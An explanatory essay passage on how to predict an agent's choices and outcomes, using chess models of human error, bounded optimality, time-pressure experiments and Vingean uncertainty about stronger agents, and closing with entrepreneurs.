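and p₀ takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to one. A player with a lower s is better at noticing small differences between moves. A player with a higher c is better at avoiding large mistakes. The model also shrinks δ when one side is far ahead, because small differences then matter less.

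For example, suppose there are three moves, and the second and third are worth 0.1 and 0.5 pawns less than the best. Regan and Haworth's estimates for two groups of players give these chances:

| Move | Player rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513) | Player rated 1900 (s = 0.153, c = 0.457) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 68% | 61% |
| 0.1 pawns worse | 31% | 33% |
| 0.5 pawns worse | 0.7% | 6.4% |

The two players make the small mistake about equally often, but the weaker one makes the large mistake nine times as often.

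The model's average forecasts were close. It implied that players rated near 2000 would choose the engine's first move 46.9% of the time, and they chose it 46.1% of the time. Regan and Haworth had estimated the skill numbers from the same games, so this is a weaker test than forecasting new games would be.

Regan's slides, also called *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, suggest that the engine that supplies the values needs to be only 200 to 400 rating points stronger than the players. So a predictor who is moderately better than the agent can use this method without knowing the best move.

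But like logit choice, the formula always gives a better move a higher probability than a worse one, so it can never predict a mistake as the most likely move. In the trap above, it would give the quiet move the higher probability for every player, including one who looks only two half-moves ahead.

### Including the agent's limits in what is best

One solution is to work out what would be best for an agent with limited time and ability. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that perfectly rational agents can exist only in trivial environments, because computing which act to choose takes time. A chess program that always eventually found the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

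They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's program, meaning its whole way of choosing, instead of to each act. Suppose a machine M has to act in an environment E. If V(l, M, E) is the average payoff when the machine runs program l, a bounded-optimal agent runs

the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E).

For example, suppose a player has 60 seconds left for 20 moves. If she thinks for ten seconds per move, she finds the best move 90% of the time, but she runs out of time after six moves and loses. If she thinks for three seconds, she finds it 60% of the time and can finish the game. Thinking for three seconds is the better policy, and a predictor who assumes she follows it should expect about eight mistakes. The commuter who ignored her shortcut because she often misjudged the traffic was optimal in the same sense.

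An agent's limits can also change the forecast for a game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, perfectly rational players never cooperate. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If their memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round.

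Psychologists use a similar approach called resource-rational analysis. They assume a person has limited time, memory or attention, work out the best way to think within those limits, and check whether people make the mistakes that this way of thinking would produce.

In a chess trap, this approach predicts a specific mistake. If a player has too little time to examine every line deeply, a short search may be her best policy in most positions. A predictor who assumes she searches this way should expect her to take the poisoned pawn, which is a more useful forecast than "she may blunder" because it specifies the move.

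Regan later added this idea to the model by also using the values that the engine gives each move early in its search, so a move that looks good at first and bad later gets a higher probability. In about 15% of positions, the model now rates an inferior move as more likely than the engine's first choice. The change raised the share of moves it predicts correctly by two or three percentage points, so traps explain some human mistakes but not most of them.

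### Limits that can excuse anything

If the predictor may choose the agent's limits after seeing the act, almost any act can count as optimal. Suppose 15 versions of a chess engine, each with a different search depth, between them favour six of the 35 legal moves. A predictor who can pick the version afterwards can explain any of the six, which is 17% of the legal moves, compared with 2.9% for a single version chosen in advance. By adding further limits, such as that the player was tired or overlooked a bishop, the predictor can eventually explain every move as optimal.

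If the predictor states the agent's limits in advance, the forecast can be shown to be wrong. For example, a predictor could assume that weak chess players choose moves like an engine with a short search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results count against that assumption, because even engines with short searches predicted strong players better than weak ones.

A limit that anyone can measure, such as the time left on a player's clock, is better still. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical programs to predict human moves and gave only one of them information about the clock. People blundered in 11.6% of positions where they had less than 5% of their starting time left. When moves for these positions were drawn from the programs' forecasts, the program with clock information blundered in 11.4% of cases and the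 one without it in 9.5%.

This difference might have arisen because players in time trouble also tend to face difficult positions. To check, Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions the same but gave the first program false information that the player had plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0%, so its forecasts did depend on the clock.

Using the clock raised the share of correctly predicted moves only slightly overall, from 55.5% to 56.2%, but from 56.6% to 59.1% when time was very short. The experiment shows that a limit the predictor can observe before the move helps to predict when people will make mistakes. It doesn't show that players use their remaining time in the best way, because the programs learned from human games with no assumption about optimality.

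### When the agent sees further

If the agent is stronger than the predictor, the predictor can't reliably find the best action, so its own choice will often be the wrong prediction. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often weaker versions of the chess engine Stockfish chose the same move as a version that searched 15 half-moves ahead.

| Half-moves the weaker version searched | Same choice as the stronger version |
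|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 9 | 63% |
| 11 | 69% |

The weaker versions still predicted many of the moves, probably because some positions have an obvious best move, such as recapturing a piece. Not every disagreement was a mistake by the weaker engine. The strongest version of Leela chose the same move as this version of Stockfish only 47% of the time, though both play very well.

When a strong agent rejects the action the predictor ranks highest, it often has a good reason. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) used engines to score the mistakes in more than 200 million moves from games between engines. A player's score is the total amount by which its moves seemed worse than the judging engine's top choices. The best version of Stockfish averaged −0.29 per game, which means its moves seemed better than those choices by more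 than a quarter of a win. Scores can be negative because the judging engine's estimate can change after a move. Ismail concludes that engines with negative scores were better than the engines that judged them.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A predictor who can't forecast a strong agent's moves may still be able to forecast the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell from their moves who is stronger, and in any position he would guess the same move for either player. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win.

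Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. Suppose the airport is ten blocks east and ten blocks north on a grid of streets. There are 184,756 shortest routes, so a passenger who guesses one at random will almost certainly be wrong. But the driver chooses each turn to reach the airport, so any route he takes will end there, and if a street is closed, he will find another way.

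A predictor becomes less confident about a smarter agent's exact actions and more confident about their result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he couldn't write a convincing story about a person with greatly increased intelligence. Someone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

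Elo ratings show how confident a predictor can be about the result. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%. Stockfish 16's lead of 744 points over a player rated 2800 gives 98.6%. That figure is approximate, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. But a spectator who barely knows the rules can use it to forecast the result, even though they couldn't predict many of the moves.

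### What a forecast of the result needs

The predictor has to know the agent's goal and know that the agent is good enough at the task to achieve it. A chess master who wants her young son to enjoy their game may use her skill to lose on purpose, and a predictor who assumes she wants to win would then get the result wrong. Yudkowsky's passenger has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

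The forecast also works only if the outcome depends on skill. Intelligence doesn't help someone call a fair coin toss. In many games, both skill and luck matter, and the forecast improves as the game gets longer. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

Extra skill also stops mattering once both sides play perfectly. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however intelligent one of them is. Arbital notes that in a very simple and closed setting like this, the predictor may already know the best play, so a smarter agent can't improve on it.

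A predictor who doesn't know an agent's final goal may still be able to forecast some of the steps towards it. An Arbital article gives the example of finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Many goals require energy, so a predictor can expect the builders to want plenty of it.

### What a surprising move means

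Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the predictor gives to Deep Blue's moves. The predictor has the same forecast for either program's next move but should expect Deep Blue to play much better, so its forecast for each move doesn't determine its forecast for the game.

The difference also affects how the predictor should react to a surprise. Suppose an obvious move would give Deep Blue a 60% chance of winning. It could also sacrifice its queen. The predictor thinks there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice is brilliant and would raise Deep Blue's chance to 80%, and a 90% chance that it is a blunder and would lower it to 20%. If a random device made the sacrifice on Deep Blue's behalf, its chance of winning would be

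0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

If Deep Blue can tell whether the sacrifice works and chooses it, the predictor should raise the estimate to 80%.

A surprising move should raise the predictor's estimate of the agent's chances if the predictor had underestimated that move, and lower it if the predictor had overestimated the alternatives. Arbital's conclusion that Deep Blue's opponent should expect to do worse after an unlikely move by Deep Blue therefore holds in this example but not always. Suppose the predictor is sure that a quiet move gives Deep Blue a 50% chance of winning, and thinks the obvious move gives it 60% unless there is a hidden flaw, which is 10% likely. Before the move, the predictor's estimate of Deep Blue's chance of winning is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. If Deep Blue then plays the quiet move, the obvious one must have had the flaw, and the estimate falls to 50%.

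In both cases, the predictor can infer that the chosen move is at least as good as the rejected one by Deep Blue's own standard. The same reasoning lets a weak predictor rule out some acts in advance. Even a beginner can predict that Deep Blue won't play a move that allows checkmate on the next turn when another move wins the game. Yudkowsky's passenger can likewise be confident that his friend won't stop for a two-hour lunch when the flight leaves in an hour.

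Ruling out an inferior act works only when the predictor can see that it is inferior. A beginner who can't follow a queen sacrifice to the end shouldn't rule it out just because it looks bad. The predictor also has to judge acts by the agent's standard. A player who wants only to win has no reason to prefer a quick win to a slow one, so she may pass up an immediate checkmate if another move also wins for certain.

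### Successes that nobody can foresee

The objection about entrepreneurs that Mises Daily raised against David Friedman is an example of the same problem. An observer can't foresee an entrepreneur's new process for the same reason a beginner can't foresee Deep Blue's best moves. If the observer predicts that the entrepreneur will choose the best process already in use, the prediction will be right only if the entrepreneur fails to find a better one.

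Predicting the result instead of the action helps less in business than in chess. The predictor may know that the entrepreneur wants a profit, but customers, rivals and luck also affect whether she makes one. Skill is also harder to identify, since a few firms in a large industry will have long records of success by chance. The article similarly denies that anyone can work out in advance who will succeed and at what.

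A predictor can do better by forecasting for the whole industry. Suppose 200 firms are each looking for a cheaper process, and each independently has a 1% chance of finding one this year. A forecast that a particular firm will succeed would be wrong 99% of the time, but the chance that at least one firm will succeed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The predictor can make this forecast without knowing which firm will succeed or how the new process will work.

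Some of an entrepreneur's acts are also predictable even if the venture fails. The Mises Daily article gives the example of a shaman who buys a special costume for a rain dance. The dance won't bring rain, but his purchase affects the costume's price. A business owner may likewise bid up the price of a machine that turns out to be useless to her. According to the article, an economist doesn't need to assume in these cases that people choose effective means. The cases also fit the optimality assumption, since a predictor who knows that the shaman believes in the dance can expect him to buy the costume.
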